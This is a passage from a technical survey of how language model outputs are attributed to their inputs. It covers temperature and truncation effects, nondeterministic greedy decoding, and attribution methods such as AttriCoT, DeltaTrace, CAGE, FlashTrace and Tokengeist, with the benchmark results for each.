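| 2 | 0.550 | 0.124 | 0.584 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.147 |

As $T$ falls, the sensitivity of P(A) rises and then falls because lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. Dividing by a smaller $T$ magnifies the feature's effect on the gap between the logits, but it also pushes P(A) towards 1, where it has little room to rise. At $x = 0.4$, the sensitivity peaks at about 0.56, near $T = 0.26$.

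As $T$ approaches zero, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-x/T}$, much faster than $1/T$ grows, so the sensitivity at $x = 0.4$ is only 0.007 by $T = 0.05$. But at an exact tie ($x = 0$, $p = 0.5$), the sensitivity is $1/(4T)$, which is 2.5 at $T = 0.1$, 25 at $T = 0.01$, and grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. At any temperature above zero, P(A) still goes from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from very negative to very positive. About three quarters of that change happens between $x = -2T$ and $x = 2T$, so lowering the temperature concentrates it in a narrower band around the tie.

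Backpropagation through the fixed text "A, yes" gives 0.0449 in every row of the table, while the full derivative more than doubles between $T = 0.1$ and $T = 0.5$. The weights, prompt and feature are the same throughout. An attribution that includes the text route therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a figure obtained at one temperature may be wrong at another.

Temperature and the rule for continuing the text also affect which positions look like forks. At $T = 0.1$, writing A raises P(yes) only from 0.888 to 0.900, because the model was already very likely to write A. Tracking P(yes) from token to token would show almost no change there, even though forcing B would still lower P(yes) by 0.702. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts a token as critical if the answer becomes wrong after each of the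 likely alternatives when the model continues greedily. With sampling, some of those continuations might have reached the right answer.

### Cut-offs

Sampling makes the two-choice model's average behavior a smooth function of $x$, but top-k and top-p put jumps back into it.

Suppose the model samples its first token at $T = 1$ with an unusually low top-p threshold of 0.6. At $x = 0.40$, P(A) is 0.599, just short of the threshold, so the sampler keeps both tokens and P(yes) is 0.618. At $x = 0.41$, P(A) is 0.601. A reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler drops B, and P(yes) jumps to 0.901. The derivative at $x = 0.40$ is still 0.2275, so a linear estimate gives a rise of only 0.002.

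The same can happen at less extreme settings. In Hydari and Iqbal's support example, the top two actions have a combined probability of 0.839. With a top-p threshold of 0.84, the sampler also keeps "ask for clarification" and selects it 14.5% of the time. Raising the logit for "look up the order" from 2.5 to 2.514 removes "ask for clarification" completely. With top-k, the jump happens when two tokens swap places at the cut-off. If $k = 2$ and the logit for "ask for clarification" overtakes the one for "escalate the case", the probability of asking for clarification jumps from 0 to 24%, and the probability of escalating drops from 24% to 0.

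A token below the cut-off has no chance of being written, so a feature that slightly promotes it has no influence through that token. In Hydari and Iqbal's formulas, the sampler applies temperature before the cut-off, so changing the temperature can also change which tokens survive. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, their example keeps two actions at $T = 0.5$ and three at $T = 1$. In the experiments in *p-less Sampling* (2025), truncation rules differed a lot in how much variety they allowed at high temperatures, and for some rules variety rose so abruptly that reasoning suffered.

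### Temperature in real models

Raising the temperature makes a model's outputs more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with 15 samples each. But temperature isn't the only influence. When the model thought in a mix of languages at temperature 1, its outputs were about as diverse as when it thought in English at temperature 2. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) also argue in *LLM Probability Concentration* that alignment training leaves a model with fewer plausible next steps, which would reduce the effect of temperature.

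Average scores often change much less than the texts do. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared greedy decoding with temperature 1 for four models on 1,094 questions, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a small DeepSeek model sampled three times at temperature 0.6 gave the same answer each time on 93% of a set of logic questions. Llama 3.1 8B was less stable on mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 67% with greedy decoding to 60% with sampling, although the test had only 60 problems.

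High temperatures seem to harm text mainly at a few positions. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) argue that high temperatures reduce accuracy by causing wrong continuations at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to recognize these positions and used greedy decoding there, which gave a better balance of quality and variety. Wang and colleagues set separate temperatures for high-entropy tokens and all others. Raising the temperature for high-entropy tokens worked much better than raising it for the others, where doing so could turn the text into nonsense. However, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that mixing temperatures usually adds little if one tunes a single temperature to the number of attempts, even though harder questions are less likely to share a good temperature.

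### Greedy decoding on real hardware

Greedy decoding can produce different texts from the same prompt, although it should give the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

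The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. This can switch the chosen token if the top two logits are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another.

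Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on a graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a forward pass normally repeats exactly when the server processes the same set of requests. The lab attributes the change to batch size, which varies with the number of other users' requests and affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Its experiment supports this explanation. After the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to use the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed generation, in one test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34% for its version, which can also reproduce sampled text from a seed.

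In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) derived the exact condition under which rounding changes the greedy choice: it must shift another token's logit relative to the top token's by more than the gap between them. When they ran the same models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed. For a small model on GSM8k, the median gap was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged, compared with 5.9 at matching positions in outputs that agreed. Rounding typically shifted the difference between two logits by about 0.04. With errors of this size, the two-choice model would reliably write A at $x = 0.4$, but at $x = 0.01$ its choice could depend on the hardware. Sensitivity at low temperatures also becomes very large in this narrow band around a tie.

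Changing the format can change the text without changing the result. The small model gave identical text in both formats for 41% of the GSM8k problems and the same final answer for 58%. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical code only 26% of the time, but the two versions both passed or both failed the tests 98% of the time. On GSM8k, however, changing the format changed whether that model's answer was correct for 19 of 100 problems. Its accuracy rose only from 27% to 28%, because nearly as many answers became wrong as became right.

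Longer reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 using BF16 arithmetic, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were zero.

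Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but neither this nor restoring the random number generator removes every difference between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation in systems that use tools: the program may retrieve different documents for the prompt, handle a malformed reply differently, or query a database that has changed since the last run. If researchers edit a prompt, run the system again and get a new answer, they can't attribute the change to the edit until they know how often the answer changes without it.

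## What does an attribution measure when the generated text is held fixed?

Researchers most often avoid this variation between runs with fixed-text attribution, in which the model writes nothing new. They take a prompt and the text the model has already generated from it, edit something early, such as a sentence of the prompt, and feed everything back in with the rest unchanged. The model assigns a probability to each of the original tokens that follow the edit, and the attribution is the change in those probabilities.

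### Scoring a text instead of writing it

For a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the usual score is the log-probability of the response:

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier response tokens, $y_{<t}$. Generating the response took $L$ forward passes, but scoring it takes one, without sampling, because all the tokens are known in advance. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as coercing the model to include the tokens of the original response. Those tokens are constants, and their log-probabilities change smoothly with the network's activations, so backpropagation works again.

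In the two-choice model, we score the text "A, yes" with the feature at 0.4 and again with the feature at zero. Removing the feature lowers the log-probability of A from −0.513 to −0.693, and that of "yes" after A from −0.105 to −0.127. The feature therefore contributes 0.180 to A and 0.022 to "yes". The total is 0.202, so the feature made this text 1.22 times as probable.

The 0.022 comes from the cache route, in the branch the model sampled. The 0.180 measures the feature's effect on the choice between A and B, which is where the text route begins. But neither number depends on what the model would have answered after B.

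### Three levels of causal question

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels for studying causes in a chain of thought. The first is the model's internal reasoning, such as how its representation of one thought affects its representation of a later one. The second is the distribution of steps or trajectories the model might produce, which researchers study by resampling. The third, which they call "local causality", is a single existing chain of thought, and fixed-text attribution belongs at this level.

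We can ask a different question about the feature in the two-choice model at each level. Internally, we can ask how it produces a gap of 0.4 between the logits of A and B. For the distribution, we can ask how much it changes P(yes), which falls from 0.618 to 0.524 without it. For the text "A, yes", we can ask how much more probable the feature made it, which is a factor of 1.22.

### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, scores how much each part of a text influences every later part that the model wrote. It first divides the text into units, which in the experiments were sentences or lines of the prompt and blocks of the response separated by blank lines. If the reasoning had more than 100 blocks, the researchers merged neighboring ones.

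For each response unit $y_t$, AttriCoT measures $S_t$, the average log-probability of the unit's tokens. It then describes this number with a linear equation:

$$S_t = \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t$$

$I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the attributions to earlier units of the prompt and the response, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ is everything the equation leaves out. The equations for all the response units together form a structural causal model, which describes a system as equations with separate random inputs.

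To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the shortened text, and records the new log-probabilities of all later units. It then fits the equations by linear regression. A text with $S$ prompt units and $T$ response units requires $S + T$ forward passes, plus one for the complete text if its log-probabilities aren't already available. The number of passes therefore grows linearly with the number of units, even though the number of pairs grows quadratically.

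With one removal per unit, the regression has just enough distinct measurements to determine the coefficients. Each coefficient is the drop in a unit's log-probability when an earlier unit is removed. This drop includes indirect influence through the cache route, because the model recomputes the activations of all the units in between. But the wording of those units stays the same.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its large reasoning model. For each response unit, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and plotted how far the unit's log-probability fell. They treated a larger area under this curve as a sign of better attribution.

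The closest competitor was a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). It hides one sentence at a time and measures how much the probabilities of all candidate tokens shift at each later position. The table gives the percentage by which AttriCoT's area exceeded the masking method's.

| Dataset | Problems | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
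|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 1,319 | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 (harder math) | 500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 1,400 | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 198 | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 564 | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

Prompting language models to rank the units worked much less well. On GSM8K, the best of these rankings reached 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's area.

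The test somewhat favors AttriCoT, because it measures the same thing that AttriCoT uses to rank the units. When the test removes only one unit, no ranking can beat AttriCoT's. The comparison is more informative when the test removes several units, since the effects of removing units one at a time might not predict the effect of removing several together. On the logic puzzles, AttriCoT had almost no advantage overall.

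In AttriCoT's scores, a reasoning step's influence on later steps generally falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. The prompt's influence is generally strong on the first units of the response, then weakens, and grows again in the middle and later parts. Wei and colleagues think the model may be checking its answer against the question at that point, but they haven't tested this.

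### Redundant steps

Removing one unit at a time can miss steps that duplicate each other. Suppose a number appears three times in the reasoning. The model gives it a probability of 0.95 in the next line if at least one copy remains, and 0.05 if none does. Removing any single copy leaves that probability at 0.95, so each copy gets a score of zero, although together they raise the log-probability by 2.94.

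Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, solve this problem. We add the three copies in every possible order and average how much each one changes the score when we add it. Only the first copy added changes the score, and each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.98. By 2023, researchers were using Shapley values on GPT-4's chains of thought for this reason. But an exact calculation needs a score for every combination of steps, about a million for 20 steps.

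Fitting a regression to a sample of combinations takes less computation. *ContextCite* (2024) did this for sources in the prompt, using between 32 and 256 versions of the context with different sources missing. A variant of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, which doubles the computation but increased the area by at most about 1%. With 100 units there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the variant tries just 100 of them, so it will usually miss any particular pair of duplicates.

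*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that repeating a passage in the context can increase or split the credit it receives, even if the output doesn't change. The paper also describes how the question can absorb the credit, because removing it makes the response much less probable regardless of the evidence.

### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps duplicates from hiding each other's effects by masking all the prompt tokens of interest at once and then dividing up the total effect. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with each of those tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. The difference between the two response scores, $\Delta F$, is the total effect to divide.

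An ordinary derivative would divide it inaccurately, because it describes a tiny change and masking is a large one. In the two-choice model, removing the feature lowers the log-probability of "yes" after A by 0.0218, while multiplying the derivative at $x = 0.4$ by 0.4 gives 0.0200. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

$$m = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here $a$ is the input to an operation inside the network, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the original and masked runs. Multiplying this slope by the change in the input always gives the exact change in the output.

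Some operations multiply two quantities that both change. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace attributes 0.6 to the change in the value (the average weight times the change in the value) and 0.4 to the change in the weight (the average value times the change in the weight). The two amounts add up to the full change of 1.0.

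DeltaTrace applies such rules backward through the whole network, much as backpropagation does with derivatives. Each prompt token gets a positive score if it supported the response or a negative one if it opposed it. The scores add up to $\Delta F$, and they can be summed over a sentence or passage to score it as a whole. But a correct total doesn't prove that the division among tokens is right, since other rules for splitting a product would give the same total. The scores also depend on what replaces the masked tokens. And although DeltaTrace works with the network's internal activations, its explanation is still local, because it covers only the probability of one given response.

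### Deletion tests

Liang and colleagues evaluated DeltaTrace partly with two deletion tests, RISE and MAS. Both mask the prompt tokens in 20 steps, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and score the same response after each step. They rescale the score to run from 1 for the full prompt to 0 when all eligible tokens are masked.

RISE is the area under the resulting curve. If the attribution ranks the important tokens highest, the score drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that RISE depends only on the ranking. MAS also takes the size of the attributions into account, by adding a penalty when the remaining score differs from the remaining share of attribution. For example, if the masked tokens had 80% of the attribution, the score should have fallen to about 0.2.

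The main comparison was with FlashTrace (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*), which traces importance back through the reasoning to the prompt. The table shows six of the 13 tasks, all with Qwen3-8B. "Evidence found" is the share of relevant tokens that the attribution ranked near the top. For HotpotQA, it is instead the share of questions for which the attribution found every supporting fact.

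| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find numbers for eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 | 8% | 14% |
| Find eight numbers for one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 | 20% | 25% |
| Follow ten variable assignments | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.198 | 0.184 | 83% | 91% |
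| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.100 | 75% | 85% |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA (longer chains of facts) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. On Qwen3.5-9B, which uses a different kind of attention in some layers, it beat FlashTrace on 9 tasks by RISE and 12 by MAS.

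In the first row of the table, DeltaTrace found more of the evidence but did worse on both deletion tests. Getting a low RISE score is evidently different from finding a large share of the known evidence, even for texts that the model wrote itself.

### Why was it probable, and what else would the model have written?

Fixed-text attribution addresses why a text was probable, not what the model would have written if something had been different. These questions can have different answers when, early in the text, another token was almost as likely as the one sampled.

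In a variant of the two-choice model, the chance of "yes" is the same after B as after A, so the choice between A and B has no effect on the answer. The scores for "A, yes" are still 0.180 for A and 0.022 for "yes". But removing the feature now lowers P(yes) by only 1.9 percentage points, from 0.900 to 0.881, compared with 9.4 points in the original model. Scoring "A, yes" can't distinguish the two models, because the scores don't depend on what the model does after B.

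If we replace A with B in the original model's text and score "yes" again, its log-probability falls by 1.52, so the answer depends heavily on this token. But the fall is the same whether A had a probability of 0.599, as at temperature 1, or 0.982, as at temperature 0.1, so it doesn't measure how easily the model could have written B.

In longer texts, replacing a token causes another problem. Suppose a model opens a proof with "Algebraically" but was almost as likely to open with "Geometrically". If we swap the words and keep the rest, the algebra that follows becomes very improbable, so the opening word gets a large attribution. The model might still have reached the same conclusion by geometry, but the attribution only measures how badly the algebraic proof fits the new opening. To see what the model would have written instead, we have to let it continue from "Geometrically".

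Fixed-text attribution can also exaggerate the importance of a step that the model would have restated. If we delete "6 × 7 = 42" from a calculation, the next line, "42 + 5 = 47", may become much less probable. But if the model generated its own continuation, it could work out 6 × 7 again and still arrive at 47. Macar and colleagues report that reasoning models often bring back an idea after an experimenter removes it.

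Shilpika and colleagues describe a case in which a token's attribution score did not predict the new response when the token was replaced. They gave a small Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe, labeled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave a muddled response. The second half of the word "Passage" got a negative attribution, which means that the muddled response would have been more probable, on average, with other plausible tokens in its place. The model's top-ranked replacement turned "Passage" into "Passentence". With this change, the model gave a clearer response when run again. This is possible because a change can make an old response more probable and still make a different response the most probable one.

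The two kinds of measurement agree to some extent. Shilpika and colleagues replaced prompt tokens with plausible alternatives and let the models respond again. Replacing tokens with high attributions tended to produce fewer exact repeats of the original response. The test was small, with seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Bogdan and colleagues compared the influence of one sentence on another as measured by masking and by resampling. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of 20 reasoning texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Random variation in the resampled texts lowers these figures, and resampling also includes indirect effects, so the masking scores aren't necessarily wrong, but they are a poor guide to what the model would write.

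### What a good deletion score leaves untested

RISE and MAS can't detect this problem because they also hold the response fixed. They would give the original two-choice model and its variant the same result, since removing the feature lowers the log-probability of "A, yes" by 0.202 in both. An attribution can therefore do very well on these tests without capturing how the choice of token affected the answer.

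Scoring the whole response can even favor the wrong ranking of prompt words. Suppose removing one prompt word lowers the probability of the response's opening word from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing another lowers the probability of the final answer from 0.9 to 0.5. The log-probability falls by 1.10 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, so a deletion test favors an attribution that ranks the first prompt word higher. But if the model gives the same answer after any opening, that prompt word only affected the phrasing.

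FlashTrace's results suggest that the tests may also miss differences in how far a method traces back through the reasoning. On MoreHopQA, its RISE score was 0.127 with no extra tracing through the reasoning and 0.133 with three rounds of it. This small difference could mean that the extra tracing adds little or that the test can't detect what it adds.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests an attribution by deleting the sentences it selected, generating a new response, and measuring whether that response still supports the original statement. The paper also scores the original wording for comparison. It finds a limit to how much deleting sentences can change the output, because a model may produce plausible text from what it learned in training. A sentence may therefore have made a statement more probable without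 being needed for it.

### When holding the text fixed makes sense

Fixed-text attribution takes much less computation than resampling. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, the average response had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Removing each sentence once takes 144 forward passes. Sampling 100 new continuations from every sentence would take 14,400 runs and, if each continuation were about as long as the text it replaced, roughly 30 million generated tokens. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass per response, and took 11.4 seconds in total for 16 examples.

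Attribution with the generated text held fixed works even for texts that the model would rarely produce again. If a harmful reply appears once in 10,000 runs, resampling from the prompt will mostly produce other replies, but researchers can still measure which parts of the prompt made the harmful one more probable.

Wei and colleagues argue that local attribution is useful for explaining specific steps that a user might see. For example, a doctor reading a generated summary may want to know which line of the patient's record a dose came from. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much what the model might have written on another run. Macar and colleagues consider a single chain of thought inadequate for understanding causal influence. Their objection is convincing if the doctor asks whether the model would have recommended the same dose without that line, but less so if the doctor only wants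 to find the source.

Even finding the source can be difficult when the model copies information into its reasoning. If the dose appears in both the record and the chain of thought, removing it from the record may hardly affect the log-probability of the final answer, because the fixed text still contains it.

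## Can attributions for single steps be chained back to the prompt?

If the model copies a dose from a patient's record into its reasoning, we could trace the answer to the reasoning step that contains the dose, and then trace that step to the record. Several methods chain attributions this way. They still hold the text fixed, but they explain each part of it by the parts before it, including those the model wrote.

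### How reasoning absorbs the credit

Pan and colleagues, who developed FlashTrace, tested attribution without chaining. They gave Qwen3-8B a text containing variable assignments, such as X1 = 7 and X2 = X1, and attributed its answer to all the earlier tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%.

The recovery rate is the share of the relevant prompt tokens that the attribution ranks in the top 10% of the prompt. It fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the attribution no longer helped to find the relevant tokens. These figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

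The attribution correctly gives more weight to the reasoning, because the answer depends on it directly. But finding out which line of the prompt mattered requires a second step.

### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz add that step with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). They compare it with what they call row attribution, which scores the influence of all earlier tokens on each output token, discards the scores for the influence of generated tokens, and adds up the rest.

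CAGE keeps the scores of generated tokens. It applies an existing attribution method, the base method, to every generated token. The results form a table with one row per generated token and one column per earlier token. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum, so that the scores in each row add up to one. This gives a token graph, whose nodes are tokens and whose edges are the scaled scores.

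If $A$ is the matrix of these scores, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the total influence of every token on every later one is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences that pass through one token in between, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward through the text, which limits the length of any path.

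Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model generates g1 and then g2. The scaled scores are:

| | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 draws on | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| g2 draws on | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

To explain g2, CAGE splits g1's 0.7 share between p1 and p2 in the proportions of g1's own row. So p1 gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, and p2 gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. Row attribution ignores g1 and compares only the direct shares of 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 33% to p1 and 67% to p2, the reverse of CAGE's ranking.

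In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz reduce the computation by using whole sentences as nodes. Some base methods score tokens, and CAGE averages these scores over each pair of sentences. Other methods remove one sentence at a time and score sentences directly.

### How much chaining helps CAGE

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). They used three sets of problems. Math contains multi-step word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, MoreHopQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and Facts contains tasks in which the model must list three of nine claims from the prompt.

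The Math experiments measured attribution coverage, counting a relevant prompt sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE covered more sentences than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest improvement was from 0.196 to 0.458, with the base method ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

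All three losses were with base methods that use gradients, and all were small:

| Base method | Model | Row attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Integrated gradients | Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.399 |

The best coverage in the experiment was only 0.635. The measure also assumes that credit should be spread fairly evenly over the relevant sentences, but the model may not have used them evenly.

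CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons on the deletion tests RISE and MAS, where lower scores are better. Some improvements were substantial, such as a drop in RISE from 0.195 to 0.154 on Math with Qwen 3 8B, using sentence removal as the base method. Others were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts with a different base method. Many of the comparisons share the same problems, so the 120 results aren't independent.

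An example from a smaller version of Facts shows how easily a chained score can be overinterpreted. The response listed claims 2, 3 and 5 from the prompt. When the researchers used CAGE to explain the last two items, it also attributed them to claim 2. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. But CAGE attributes later items to claim 2 whenever the first item influences them, and that influence could just as well concern the format of the list.

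### FlashTrace

Chaining over tokens instead of sentences takes a lot of compute because the base method has to run once for every token of the reasoning. FlashTrace avoids this by attributing a whole span of tokens at once.

It uses a property of attention. When a token at position $i$ attends to position $j$, it receives a vector $v_j$ multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The vector is the same for every token that attends to $j$. The total contribution of $j$ to a span $S$ is therefore

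$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three answer tokens attend to a prompt token with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies that token's vector once by 0.6. It does this for each attention head in each layer.

To turn a contribution $z$ into a score, it compares $z$ with the span's summed vector $y$:

$$\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1)$$

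The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, 1) and $z$ is (2, 0), subtracting $z$ reduces this sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If $z$ is (−1, 0), subtracting it increases the sum to 5, and the score is zero because FlashTrace, like CAGE, has no negative scores.

FlashTrace first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. It then makes a recursive hop, attributing the reasoning with each token weighted by the credit it just received. It scales the second result by the reasoning's share of the credit from the first step. In the example with p1 and p2, one hop gives the same 0.66 and 0.34 as CAGE, because only one generated token lies between the prompt and the answer.

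With longer reasoning, one hop can leave much of the credit untraced to the prompt. If 90% of the credit in each pass goes to the reasoning, only 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19% has reached the prompt after one hop, and 34% after three. Pan and colleagues still use one hop in their main experiments because further hops didn't improve their results.

#### Speed and accuracy

For a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 5,000, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds. IFR (Information Flow Routes), the fastest of the other methods and the one FlashTrace builds on, took more than 38 minutes. Most of this speedup comes from treating the span as one target, which also makes the attributions somewhat less accurate. On MoreHopQA, a version that chained through every reasoning token separately had a RISE score of 0.116, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace (lower is better), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

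The next table shows recovery rates on tasks where Pan and colleagues knew which prompt tokens were relevant. They used 100 correct responses from Qwen3-8B for every task except HotpotQA, for which they used 66.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find numbers for two keys | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Find numbers for eight keys | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Find two numbers for one key | 55.6% | 57.5% |
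| Follow four variable assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow ten variable assignments | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 38.4% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace has a large advantage on variable assignments, where the answer depends on a chain of earlier statements, and little or none on simple lookups. This is the pattern we would expect if chaining helps. (The exact figures depend on the setup, and FlashTrace did better on ten assignments in the DeltaTrace experiments.)

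The deletion tests give much weaker support. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace had a better RISE score than IFR (0.128 versus 0.146), but it does about as well with no hops, so chaining can't explain its lead. The first hop made RISE slightly worse and improved MAS only from 0.209 to 0.205, although Pan and colleagues write that it significantly improves the attribution.

*Tracing the Evidence* finds a larger benefit in models that reason about images. Its method, VTRACE, adds up all paths with a formula like CAGE's, but weights longer paths differently instead of scaling the rows. In one example, a question depended on a police officer's cap in the picture. The relevant part of the image ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest path, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all paths. Without chaining, VTRACE's deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273, a much larger effect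 than the hops had in FlashTrace. This may be because evidence from an image reaches the answer along many weak paths, and one or two hops capture only some of them.

Pan and colleagues list cases where their method does badly. When many tokens each contribute a little, each gets little credit, and the important tokens may not rank near the top. Formatting tokens can receive more credit than seems warranted. Opposite contributions to different tokens of a span could also, in principle, cancel when FlashTrace adds them, although Pan and colleagues report no harm from this in practice.

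### Chaining across a conversation

The same problem occurs in long conversations, where a model may summarize a document in one turn and rely on its summary many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls the loss of the original source "provenance collapse". In one example, an airline's support agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Direct attribution points to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The claim goes back to an earlier judgment that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance entry from a database.

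Tokengeist starts from a phrase in the model's response and uses a base method to find up to three earlier turns that influenced it most. What it does next depends on who wrote the turn:

- If the user or the system prompt supplied the text, the trace stops there.
- If the text is the result of a tool, such as a database search, the trace continues at the turn where the model called the tool.
- If the model wrote the turn, Tokengeist attributes that whole turn to the turns before it.

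This continues for up to eight steps. Afterwards, Tokengeist removes links that are much weaker than the strongest link from the same turn.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations in the ConFETTI and TauBench collections. Language models drew a reference graph of each phrase's sources. The table compares a single pass with chaining for three base methods. Source recall is the share of original sources found. Edge F1 combines the share of predicted links that are in the reference graph with the share of reference links found. The two attention-based methods use Llama 3.1 8B.

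| Base method | Conversations | Source recall, single pass | Source recall, chained | Edge F1, single pass | Edge F1, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | ConFETTI | 34.6% | 92.6% | 39.5% | 72.1% |
| Average attention | TauBench | 18.6% | 89.1% | 20.3% | 52.5% |
| AttnTrace | ConFETTI | 51.9% | 91.8% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| AttnTrace | TauBench | 35.5% | 76.8% | 14.7% | 20.2% |
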